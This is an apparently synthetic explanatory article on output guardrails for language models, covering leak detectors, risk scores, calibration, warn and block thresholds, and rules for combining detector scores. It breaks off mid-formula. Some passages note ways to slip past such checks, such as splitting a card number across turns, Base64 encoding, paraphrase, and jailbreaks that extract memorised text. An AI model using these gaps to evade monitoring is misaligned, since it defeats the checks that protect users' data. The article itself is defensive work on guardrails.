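# Risk scores, warnings, masking and blocking in output guardrails for language models

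## What an output guardrail checks and what it can do

An output guardrail is software that checks a language model's response before a reader or another program receives it, and can change or withhold the response. Companies add guardrails to customer-service assistants, coding tools and internal search because a model may reveal information the reader has no right to see, or write something harmful, such as working attack instructions. A guardrail is separate from any refusal behavior the model learned in training. It consists of detectors, each for one kind of problem, and rules that turn their findings into an action.

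Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, which documents a commercial guardrail, shows where an output guardrail usually sits. One check inspects the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and a second inspects the model's response before the application delivers it. Google Cloud advises separate settings for the two checks. The input check mainly guards against attacks and users pasting in secrets, while the output check mainly guards against leaks and harmful text.

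In a hypothetical example, a bank's support assistant sends 100,000 responses a day, and 500 of them contain a leak, meaning information the reader is not entitled to receive. A customer's balance is a leak if it appears in another customer's chat, but not in their own. The text looks the same in both cases, so the guardrail also needs the reader's identity.

### How a leak gets into a response

Sensitive information in a response usually comes from the application itself. Before the model writes, the application gives it retrieved documents, the results of tools such as a database lookup, and the earlier turns of the conversation, and any of this can reappear in the response. *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls it a mistake to rely on the model to filter its own output, since models do output personal data and passwords,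 especially when tool results or documents contain them.

The other source is training data. A model can store particular passages word for word, which *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) says is more likely with rare or often repeated sequences, larger models and longer prompts. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested this with 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from a public training set. They gave models of the Pythia family up to 80 tokens (word fragments) of the text that preceded each item and let the model continue with its most probable words. The version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the version with 160 million reproduced 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses far more often than phone numbers.

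Those are small, old models, and a bank customer is unlikely to type the exact lead-in from a training document. However, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work that used special prompts and jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards) to extract substantial parts of copyrighted books almost verbatim from larger commercial models. Live records in the context are probably the bigger danger for the bank, unless it has also trained the model on old customer chats.

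An assistant that acts as an agent shows responses to the customer, but it also writes to memory, passes text to other agents and fills logs. AWS recommends applying one filter to all of these outputs. However, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information), its own filter skips the arguments a model passes to a tool. A customer's email address can therefore end up unmasked in a file. Microsoft offers agent builders separate checks, still in preview, on tool calls and on what the tools return.

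### Spans and whole responses

A card number is a span, a continuous stretch of text that software can locate and mask while leaving the rest readable. Other problems can't be confined to a span. The list of risks in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, includes examples of both. One risky response contains a configuration with a live pair of access keys, while its harmless counterpart gives the set-up steps for the same tool. Removing the keys makes the first response similar to the second. Another risky response is a complete exploit for Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw, while its harmless counterpart explains how to detect and repair the flaw. Deleting a few characters wouldn't make the exploit safe, because the harm comes from the steps taken together.

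A paraphrase of a confidential plan is similar to the exploit. The sentence "The bank will leave the northern towns by spring" contains no account number or any other listed data type, but the sentence as a whole leaks the plan.

Guardrail products handle harmful content and sensitive data differently. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one large model that detects harmful content and manipulation attempts, and a separate, lighter component that finds and masks sensitive spans. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, only the sensitive-information filters can mask text. If a response triggers the violence filter, the guardrail can only block it or send it whole.

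### The detectors

The simplest detector is a pattern, usually a regular expression, which describes the shape of a string, such as sixteen digits, possibly in groups of four. Patterns are very fast, but they also match order numbers and tracking codes of the same shape. A checksum rules out most of these. Card numbers end in a digit chosen so that the whole number passes the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. The dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. Changing any single digit makes it fail. A random string of sixteen digits passes one time in ten. Canadian social insurance numbers use the same test.

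US phone numbers have no check digit, which makes them hard to distinguish from other numbers. Subramani and colleagues improved on existing patterns and added rules that validate area codes and check for signs of a part number nearby, but only about three in ten of the strings their detector flagged as phone numbers were phone numbers. One false positive was 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in programming, which begins with the Dallas area code 214.

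Pattern matching still accounts for most detections of secrets with a fixed format. In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail from several detectors and removed them one at a time. On synthetic prompts containing personal data, the full system caught 70% of the leaks. It caught only 15% without patterns, but still caught 70% without its entity recogniser. Patterns alone caught none of the 45 policy violations in a second set.

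An entity recogniser is a trained model that uses the surrounding words to label spans of text by type. It can find names and street addresses, which have no fixed format. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's guardrail system, whose recogniser returns each piece of text it finds, paired with its type. Context helps such a model distinguish a person from a company. AWS, for example, does not count "John Doe Organization" as a personal name. Because the model relies on context, it is weaker on single words and short phrases. Many recognisers also give each span a confidence score. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* includes a sample configuration for Presidio, Microsoft's open-source recogniser, that ignores card numbers scored below 0.8 and email addresses scored below 0.6.

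Guard models are language models trained or prompted to judge whether a text breaks a policy, so they can handle violations that have no fixed wording. Their output varies. The leak-detection prompt in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes the forbidden disclosures and requires a one-word answer, BLOCK or ALLOW. *FlexGuard* (2026) has the model output a category and a risk score from 0 to 100 that measures severity. A newer design, *PGuard* (2026), avoids a second reading of the text by running small classifiers on the internal states of the model that is writing. The classifiers produce a probability for each risk category at every position.

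The last type of check compares the response with text the organisation wants to protect. IBM's version first uses a quick vector search to find passages of similar meaning, and then compares their wording with the response. DeLuca and colleagues designed it for verbatim or nearly verbatim reuse, so a thorough paraphrase may get through. The check also requires a copy of the protected text. Looser matching can cause more false alarms. On a small synthetic set of company scenarios, the system of Desai and colleagues, which matches text against a map of internal terms, acted on 78.6% of the harmless prompts. Pattern matching alone acted on 50% and caught just as many leaks.

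### From finding to action

In IBM's system, the detectors run in parallel without access to each other's findings, and a separate policy manager decides what to do. This allows rules that no single detector could apply. For example, a policy can permit a person's name and mildly abusive language but block any sentence that combines a name with hate.

At its mildest, a guardrail releases the response unchanged. It can also log the response, which still delivers it unchanged but keeps a record. This is useful for trying out settings on live traffic. AWS calls it detect mode, Google Cloud calls it "inspect only", and Microsoft calls it annotation. A guardrail can also hold a response until a person has looked at it, or mask it by replacing or hiding spans and delivering the rest, for instance with {NAME} in place of a name. Finally, it can block a response by withholding all of it or cutting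 it off while the model is still producing it, usually sending a fixed message instead.

Products differ in which actions they offer. agentgateway can reject, mask or only audit a response. According to *Contains PII*, the PII check in OpenAI's guardrails library can mask the user's input but can only block the model's output.

The remaining action, "warn", is an unreliable term for comparing products. Google's *About DLP for Gmail* and Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* describe data loss prevention (DLP) controls on what employees send or copy. Hadrian's *Guardrails* and LLM Gateway's documentation describe gateways, programs that sit between an application and its models.

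| Product | Setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gmail | Warn users | The sender sees an alert and may send anyway |
| Microsoft, employees' devices | Block with override | The copy fails unless the user overrides the block |
| Desai and colleagues, prompts | Warning | The user must confirm before the prompt goes to the model |
| Hadrian, gateway | Warn | The text goes through with warning headers, which software can read |
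| LLM Gateway, requests only | Warn | The request goes through and the gateway logs the violation |

The effect of a "warn" rule varies even within Gmail. If the employee uses a third-party email program, Google treats the rule as a block. If a later background scan of a message sent from Gmail itself triggers the rule, Google lets the message go out and records it in the log.

The confirmation button does not work as well for a model's responses. In Gmail, the person who sees the alert wrote the message and can still correct it. No person writes the bank assistant's response, and its reader is the one who should not see the data, so a warning above someone else's card number does not prevent the disclosure.

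### Counting the errors

Suppose the bank's guardrail catches 90% of the leaks and also acts on 1% of the harmless responses. One day then looks like this:

| | Guardrail acts | Guardrail releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains a leak | 450 | 50 (missed leaks) | 500 |
| Response is harmless | 995 (false positives) | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real leaks that the guardrail catches, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of its interventions that were right, here 450 of 1,445, or 31%. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all responses that contain a leak, is only 0.5%. Harmless responses outnumber leaks by 199 to 1, so intervening wrongly on 1% of them produces 995 false alarms, more than twice the number of leaks caught. If half of all responses contained leaks, the same guardrail would have a precision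 of 99%.

IBM saw this effect in practice. Its self-harm detector had a precision of 96% on a test set in which such texts were common. DeLuca and colleagues then ran it on public contributions to an open-source project, and its precision on one part of the submissions fell to 37.5%. The detector missed no real cases there and flagged a smaller share of the harmless texts than in the test (0.24%, against 2%), but the published rates imply that only about one text in 700 was a real case.

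Papers on leakage may use "recall" differently from the table above, where higher recall is better. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses it for the fraction of sensitive tokens in the prompt that reappear in the output, so higher recall is worse.

### One response through the pipeline

A bank customer, Daniel, asks what happened to a transfer. A database lookup returns the recipient's record along with his own, and the model writes: "Your £300 transfer to Joan Pike (card 4111 1111 1111 1111) is on hold. Our fraud team suspects her account and plans to freeze it on Friday."

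The span detectors run first. A pattern finds the card number, which passes the Luhn test, and an entity recogniser finds the name. The guardrail then uses information about the reader, Daniel, to decide what to mask. He entered Joan Pike's name himself when he made the transfer, so it stays. The card number is not his, so the guardrail replaces it with a placeholder.

A guard model then scores the masked text. In this example, the risk score is the estimated probability that the text still contains a leak, and it is 0.62 because of the second sentence, which is about the fraud team. The bank has set a warn threshold of 0.30, above which a response is no longer simply released, and a block threshold of 0.80, above which the guardrail withholds the whole response. The score falls in the warn band between them, where the bank could show a notice, hold the response or only log it. The bank has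 chosen to hold it, and an employee deletes the second sentence and sends the first. If the language model had stopped after the first sentence, the score might have been 0.04, and the guardrail would have released the masked response immediately.

Masking comes before scoring because the card number in the original text would raise the guard model's score, and the guardrail might then block a response that only needed masking. TrueFoundry's gateway likewise removes secrets from a response before its next output step. A bank with several whole-text detectors must also combine their scores into one number, much as web firewalls have long added up points from separate rules.

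The system in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) applies two thresholds to one score, sending cases to review from 0.36 and blocking them from 0.49. It was tested only on inputs, so the results don't show how well two thresholds work on responses. Detectors can also fail to return a score in time, and Hadrian blocks by default when that happens.

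The pipeline checks each response separately, so Daniel could ask for the first eight digits of the card in one message and the last eight in the next, and neither response would match a sixteen-digit pattern. Google Cloud states that Model Armor keeps no conversation history and does not decode text in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. OpenAI's check can search encoded text for personal data, but this option is off by default.

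## What detector scores mean and how to put them on one scale

The 0.62 score that sent Daniel's message to an employee was an estimated probability of a leak. Few detectors output a probability directly. A pattern matcher's score reflects how much its developers trust the pattern, and a content filter's score may measure how serious the text is. Both usually run from 0 to 1, so a developer can't tell from the number alone what it measures, and a block threshold of 0.80 would mean something different for each detector.

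### Match confidence

Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* includes a 2019 log that shows how Presidio scores a sentence containing a name, a card number and a phone number. The card pattern is loose, so a match starts at only 0.3, but this number passed the Luhn test and Presidio raised its score to 1.0. The phone number started at 0.5 and gained 0.35 because the word "phone" was nearby. Its final score of 0.85 is also the default for any name the entity recogniser finds, but nothing suggests that the phone number and name matches are correct equally often.

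Context words can raise the score of even a very weak match. Presidio gives five digits alone a score of 0.01 as a US zip code. In the sentence "My zip code is 90210", they score 0.4 because, Microsoft explains, Presidio adds 0.35 for the context and then applies a minimum of 0.4. The 0.35 increase and the 0.4 minimum are default settings, not measurements of how often such strings are zip codes.

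Even a score of 1.0 can be wrong. In a 2022 discussion that Lightrun reproduces, a Presidio developer explained that passing a checksum sets the score to 1.0, and acknowledged that a phone number can pass the checksum for another type of number by chance. For instance, British NHS numbers have ten digits, like US phone numbers, and about one in eleven random ten-digit strings passes the NHS checksum.

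Products also use different cut-offs for these scores. Routero's *Guardrails*, the documentation of another gateway, gives a default of 0.5 and notes that phone numbers typically score 0.4. The default in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit is 0.2. With default settings, NeMo Guardrails would therefore flag a phone number with no nearby word to raise its score, but Routero would not, though both rely on Presidio.

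None of these scores depends on the reader, so Daniel's own card number would score 1.0 in his own chat.

### Probability and severity

AWS's *Score definitions* describes two kinds of score from one product. The content filters report severity in steps of 0.2. Severity measures how strongly the text matches a definition such as violence, regardless of how sure the model is. The personal-data filters report confidence that the data is present. The same threshold therefore means different things for the two kinds of filter.

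For its enterprise service, Google's *Safety and content filters* describes separate probability and severity scores for each category of harm. In one sample output, a response scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity as dangerous content. For hate speech, the same response scores 0.11 for probability (classed as negligible) and 0.28 for severity (classed as low). At the strictest setting, the API by default blocks a response if either score reaches "low", so the hate-speech severity would be enough to block this one. The web console uses only probability, so the hate-speech scores would not trigger a block there.

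Google's simpler developer interface also blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of severity. Google's *Safety settings* gives the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, although the second describes a worse injury.

The bank could run into the same problem with two responses. The first has a 0.8 probability of revealing another customer's first name, which the bank rates at a severity of 0.2. The second contains a string that is most likely a product code but has a 0.2 probability of being the password to someone's account, which the bank rates at 0.8. If the guardrail multiplies probability by severity, both responses score 0.16. But severity scores usually only rank harms, so a harm rated 0.8 need not be four times as bad as one rated 0.2. If revealing the name costs the bank £10 in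 apologies and revealing the password costs it £20,000 in fraud, the expected losses are £8 and £4,000. The remedies differ too, since masking a first name has little downside, while a person should probably check the possible password. The guardrail should therefore keep probability and severity separate until it applies a rule that uses both.

### Turning a verdict into a probability

Many guard models answer with one word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before a model picks a word, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The usual conversion, which *FlexGuard* applies to older guard models, takes the logits $z$ of the two possible answers and ignores all other tokens:

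$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Only the difference between the logits matters. If they are equal, the result is 0.5, and if "unsafe" leads by 0.49, it is 0.62.

A guard model's score looks like a probability, but it needn't match how often the model is right. One reason is that leaks may be more common in the training data than in actual use. Suppose half of the training examples contained leaks and the model's scores were accurate for that mix. If a bank then uses the model, and only one in 200 of the responses it checks contains a leak, Bayes' rule divides the odds implied by each score by 199. A raw score of 0.62 then corresponds to a probability of 0.8%, and a probability of 62% would require a raw score of about 0.997.

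### Measuring calibration

To check whether scores match reality, the bank needs responses that people have labelled as leaks or harmless. It sorts them into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of real leaks. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share of leaks}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

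Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An invented test with 1,000 responses, to which the bank has added extra leaks, could look like this:

| Score | Responses | Average score | Real leaks | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 12 (2%) | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 15 (10%) | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 30 (30%) | 0.20 | 0.020 |
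| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 20 (40%) | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.92 | 75 (75%) | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 152 | | 0.100 |

The calibration error is 10%, and every bin's average score is too high. The bank's block threshold is 0.80, so it would block the responses in the top bin, although their real probability of a leak is 75%, which falls in the warn band. Some papers instead bin by confidence in the verdict, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence that the text is harmless.

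A low calibration error doesn't make a detector useful. One that gave every response a score of 0.005 would have an error of zero on the bank's normal traffic but wouldn't distinguish leaks from harmless responses. The average can also hide large errors near the bank's thresholds, where they matter. If 98,500 of the day's responses had a gap of 0.001 and the other 1,500 a gap of 0.3, the calibration error would be only about 0.5%. The bank should check the gaps near its thresholds as well as the average.

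### Correcting the scores

Three common methods learn a correction from labelled responses that played no part in training the detector.

Temperature scaling divides the difference between the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before converting it to a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.125. This suits a model whose scores are too close to 0 and 1. It can't correct for leaks being rare, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and a temperature above 1 raises low scores.

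Platt scaling can do that, because it fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit difference or another raw detector score. For a guard trained on equal numbers of leaks and harmless responses, a slope of 1 and a shift of −5.3 would adjust the score to the bank's base rate, as described above.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of a leak. It sorts the labelled responses by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the leak rate falls as the score rises. If four equally large groups have leak rates of 2%, 10%, 8% and 40%, it merges the middle two and gives both 9%. The method can fit almost any rising curve. With few labelled leaks, however, it also fits random variation in the sample, so Platt scaling is the safer choice.

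These corrections put the bank's detector scores on a common scale, but they don't help a detector tell leaks from harmless text. Temperature and Platt scaling normally keep the responses in the same order, and isotonic regression does too, except that it can create ties. Presidio produces only a few distinct scores for each data type, so a lookup table is enough to correct them. If people label 1,000 card numbers that scored 1.0 and find that 30 belonged to someone other than the reader, the table gives such a match a 0.03 probability of being a leak. If the guardrail checks the reader's identity first, the bank should label only the matches that remain after that check. Once the guard model has its own correction, a corrected score of 0.3 from either detector means the same probability of a leak.

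### Guards with extreme scores

A correction works only if the scores vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards that differ sharply in how much their scores vary. Both judge a response together with the user's request and any image. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, has two billion parameters and processes everything in one pass. It compares its internal summary of the case with a few learned examples of safe and harmful cases, and turns the difference in similarity into a probability. GuardReasoner-VL has three billion parameters and writes out its reasoning, about 238 tokens on average, before giving a verdict.

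ResponseGuard had a calibration error of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the verdict scores were practically zero or one, and no temperature can separate two responses that both score exactly 1. The scores may be this extreme because once the model has written a paragraph concluding that a response is harmful, it is almost certain to give "harmful" as its verdict.

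The loss becomes clear when an operator needs few false alarms. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless cases, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard that had been catching 450 of the bank's 500 daily leaks would then catch about 45. Running the guard several times and counting the "harmful" verdicts probably wouldn't help much, because only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed when Na had it write its reasoning again.

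ResponseGuard was wrong more often when its scores were middling. When Na set aside the half of the cases with the least confident scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator could send the uncertain half to a slower check or a person, though half of the bank's traffic would be far too much for its employees to review. The two guards' verdicts were about equally good, with ResponseGuard slightly ahead on responses and the reasoning guard ahead on requests. The comparison covers only one reasoning guard and public tests of harmful content, so it doesn't show how reasoning guards in general score leaks.

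Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, suspected that training a guard to predict one verdict word makes it overconfident, because a single alarming phrase can decide the answer. They built LLaDA-Guard on a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. To judge a response, LLaDA-Guard hides some of its words and measures how well the model restores them, as a log-likelihood, once with the label "unsafe" in the input and once with "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods replaces the logit difference in the formula above. The standard setting uses three random maskings under each label, or six reconstructions per response.

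Averaged over seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard's calibration error was 8.75%, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 was next at 9.51%, and the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had 13.84%. Lek and colleagues also counted the cases that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. These are the worst errors for a system with two thresholds, because the score falls outside the warn band and nobody reviews the response. LLaDA-Guard made few such errors, and Qwen3Guard made substantially more.

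Calibration error is a poor measure of confident errors. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard had almost the same calibration error, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the guard gave to the correct label, so confident errors raise it sharply. A real violation with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.9, while one with a score of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9.

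Calibration also varied greatly between test sets. Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 2.5% on one set of responses and 26.6% on another. A supplier's published figure is therefore a poor guide to calibration on the bank's traffic.

*Safety Reconstructed* also tested how much the request affects a guard's score for the response, which matters particularly for output guardrails. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The response's score should barely change. Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39, and LLaDA-Guard's by 0.10. The scores from ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate prompt for judging responses, changed by 0.02 or less. With a guard like Qwen3Guard, the bank might hold a good refusal because the customer had asked how to launder money.

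### FlexGuard's severity scale

A score can be useful without being a probability. *FlexGuard* starts from the observation that platforms draw the line in different places. X, for example, permits labelled adult content that some Reddit communities don't allow. A guard trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels has one such line built in. With FlexGuard's severity score, each platform can choose its own threshold instead. For every type of harm, a rubric defines five tiers. For personal information in a response they are:

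| Tier | Score | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0–20 | No personal information |
| Low | 21–40 | One detail that many people share, such as a surname or a city |
| Moderate | 41–60 | Several details that together could identify someone, but no name |
| High | 61–80 | A name with, for example, a workplace or part of the contact details |
| Extreme | 81–100 | A full identity number, phone number or address, or personal data for sale |

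The rubric's ratings don't depend on who is reading. If the bank's assistant confirmed Daniel's own address to him, the response would still count as extreme. The sentence about the fraud team contains none of the details the rubric lists.

Most public training data is labeled only as safe or unsafe, so *FlexGuard* used a large language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, to score the examples according to the rubric. The model agreed with human annotators on 63.2% of a sample of responses. *FlexGuard* then fitted the scores to the original labels by compressing those of safe examples into the range 0 to 40 and those of unsafe ones into 40 to 100. A raw score of 50 became 20 or 70, depending on the example's label, and agreement rose to 65.1%. *FlexGuard* calls the adjusted scores "calibrated", but a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of such responses are violations.

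Training began with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It first learned to imitate the written reasoning and the scores. Reinforcement learning followed, in which each answer earned 1 point for the right category, or lost 1 for a wrong one, and earned up to 2 points for the severity score:

$$2 - \frac{4\,|\text{score} - \text{target}|}{\max(\text{target},\ 100 - \text{target})}$$

With a target of 70, an answer of 60 earns 1.43 points and an answer of 0 loses 2. Without the points for severity, average performance on responses fell from 80.3 to 65.8 on the measure explained below.

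Under the rubric, each score is a base value for the tier plus small additions for aggravating details. The trained model follows this only loosely. In a published example about torture methods, it starts from a base of 80, although the rubric's base for the extreme tier is 90, and gives a final score of 94. The tier is therefore probably more reliable than the exact number.

To test guards under different policies, the researchers built FlexBench, with 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 responses that people sorted into the five tiers with a language model's help. The strict policy accepts only benign text (a rubric threshold of 20). The moderate policy also accepts the low tier (40), and the loose policy accepts everything below high (60). Instead of using these thresholds, an operator can try every threshold on a small labelled validation set and keep the best one.

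The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall: twice their product divided by their sum. It is high only if both are. For the bank's guardrail, with its precision of 31% and recall of 90%, F1 is 46%. These are the F1 scores for responses, in percent:

| Guard | How it adapts to the policy | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | Fitted thresholds | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 80.3 |
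| FlexGuard | Rubric thresholds | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5 | A different prompt for each policy | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Fitted thresholds | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| WildGuard, 7B | Fitted thresholds | 66.7 | 54.6 | 74.6 | 65.3 |

FlexGuard with fitted thresholds beats GPT-5, a general model from 2025, by 2.9 points on average, a relative gain of 3.7%. The paper's text gives 9.64%, which doesn't follow from its results. Fitting the thresholds helped only under the loose policy, where F1 rose by more than 5 points. Under the moderate policy, the rubric's threshold of 40 did slightly better than the fitted one. An operator with no labelled data can therefore start from the rubric, but its boundary for a named tier may not be where people would put it.

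Some of the competitors look weaker than they are. Under the moderate policy, 750 of the 2,000 responses are violations, and a guard that flagged every response would score 54.5%. WildGuard's 54.6% matches that apart from rounding, so its fitted threshold was apparently useless. With its ordinary, unadjusted verdicts, WildGuard scored 77.5%. For user prompts, the paper's appendix prints identical instructions for the strict and moderate policies, which may have made it harder for GPT-5 to adapt.

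Under the strict policy, FlexGuard scores 75.8%, only about nine points above the 66.7% that flagging everything would score, so telling benign responses from mildly risky ones is evidently still hard. Only 77 of the 2,000 responses in FlexBench concern personal data, and under every policy at least a quarter of the 2,000 are violations, compared with 0.5% at the bank. The bank could use the five tiers to rank its leaks, but it would need its own labelled responses to find out how often a given score is right.

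## Combining several scores into one

Suppose three detectors check one of the bank's responses, and their calibrated scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Each score estimates the probability that the response contains a leak. The guardrail needs a single number to compare with its warn threshold of 0.30 and its block threshold of 0.80, and the usual ways of getting one give very different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the bank's guardrail does |
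|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.30 | Releases the response, since 0.30 is not above the threshold |
| Maximum | The largest of the three | 0.40 | Holds it for review |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.66 | Holds it for review |
| Naive Bayes | Adds log-odds, allowing for the base rate of 0.5% | 0.9996 | Blocks it |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the rules make different assumptions about the detectors. If all three detectors read the same sixteen digits, their scores rest on one piece of evidence, and the combined score should stay near 0.4. If each found separate evidence of the same leak, the response almost certainly contains one, because even the score of 0.2 is 40 times the base rate.

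### The maximum

The maximum, $p = \max(p_1, \dots, p_n)$, suits detectors that check the same text for the same leak. It keeps a high score from one detector however low the others are. But agreement between detectors doesn't raise the combined score, so three detectors that each score 0.4 on separate evidence still give 0.4. The maximum also tends to come from a detector that scored too high, and this gets worse with more detectors. A guardrail that uses the maximum should therefore recalibrate the combined score.

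Comparing the maximum with a threshold is the same as letting any detector trigger alone, so false positives add up. If $n$ detectors each flag a share $f$ of the harmless responses, independently of one another, together they flag

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If three detectors each flag 1% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, together they flag 2.97%. At the bank, that is about 2,955 harmless responses a day instead of 995, and even if the guardrail caught every leak, only 14% of its interventions would be on actual leaks. Ten such detectors would flag 9.6% of harmless responses. If the detectors all flag the same harmless responses, the total stays at 1%, but then they probably catch many of the same leaks too.

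### Averages and other weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, $S = \sum_i w_i s_i$. If the weights add up to 1, the sum is an average, which can smooth out errors when several detectors judge the same evidence. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) uses an average to check prompts. Four language models each score a prompt from 0 to 10, and the guard blocks it if their average reaches 6. If one model gives 10 and the others give 4, the average is 5.5, which is too low to block the prompt. The guard also rewrites each prompt five times and blocks it if the average for any version reaches 6. In effect, it averages the models' scores to limit the effect of one model's error, then takes the highest average across versions, since any version may expose the real request.

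Averaging works badly when detectors look for different things. If a card-number detector gives 0.99 and two others find nothing and give 0.01 each, the average is 0.34. Adding a fourth detector that also gives 0.01 lowers the average to 0.26, and the guardrail releases the card number.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated, so the bank would have to correct the averaged score too.

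### Points in the OWASP Core Rule Set

Web firewalls often add scores together with no upper limit. One example is the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of firewall rules from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* lists the default points for a match: 5 for a critical rule, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice.

Each matching rule only adds points to a total. The firewall runs all the rules for a request and blocks it if the total reaches the inbound threshold, 5 by default. After the application answers, the firewall runs the response rules, keeps a separate total and withholds the response if that total reaches the outbound threshold, 4 by default. The rules for leaks in responses score 4 points each, according to Varnish Software, so one match is enough to withhold a response. These rules are on by default, although OWASP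 CRS's *CRS Documentation* warns that an attacker who can plant text in a page may be able to get the page blocked for everyone.

With these defaults, adding up scores makes little difference for leaks, because a single match already blocks the response. It matters more for minor findings in requests. A warning and a notice add up to 5 points, which is enough to block a request that neither would block alone.

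With points, an operator can do the sum by hand, see which rules contributed and change one rule without retraining a model. But the total alone may not show where the points came from. OWASP CRS (2026) describes this as a weakness of version 3, whose total didn't show which "paranoia levels" the points came from. Each of the four levels adds stricter rules that cause more false positives. Version 4 keeps a total for every level, separately for requests and responses. It can also log the points from stricter rules without adding them to the total used for blocking, so an operator can try the rules out first.

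Overlapping rules are the main problem. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a request, so one such attack can easily score 15 or 20 points. A rare protocol attack may match only one rule and score 5. The total thus depends partly on how many rules people have written for each attack. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, six matches score 5, 5, 5, 3, 5 and 3, for a total of 26, just above the threshold of 25. The rare attack would pass at that setting, which is why OWASP CRS advises against thresholds above the defaults.

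The bank could have this problem with a single card number. If a card pattern, an account-number pattern and a general sixteen-digit pattern all match the number and each adds 4 points, it scores 12, while a passport number that matches one pattern scores 4. Counting each span once, at the highest score any rule gives it, would remove most of this distortion.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR calculates the probability that at least one of several independent things is true:

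$$p = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

When detectors look for different leaks, their scores can be combined into the probability that the response contains at least one. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the response contains another customer's card number, 0.4 that it contains an address and 0.2 that it reveals a confidential plan. If these leaks are independent, the probability that the response contains none of them is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.336, so the probability of at least one leak is 0.664.

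Leaks are often not independent. A card number and an address may come from the same customer record and appear together, in which case 0.66 is too high. Regardless of how the leaks are related, the combined score can't be below the highest individual score, 0.4, or above the sum of the scores, 0.9.

The noisy-OR rule does worse when all the detectors look for the same leak. Suppose twenty such detectors find nothing unusual and each returns the base rate of 0.5%. The rule combines these scores into a risk of 9.5%, nineteen times the base rate.

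### Adding log-odds

Naive Bayes is the rule for independent evidence of the same leak. It works with odds, $p/(1-p)$, or with their logarithm, which I will write as $\text{logit}(p)$. With a base rate $\pi$, the formula is

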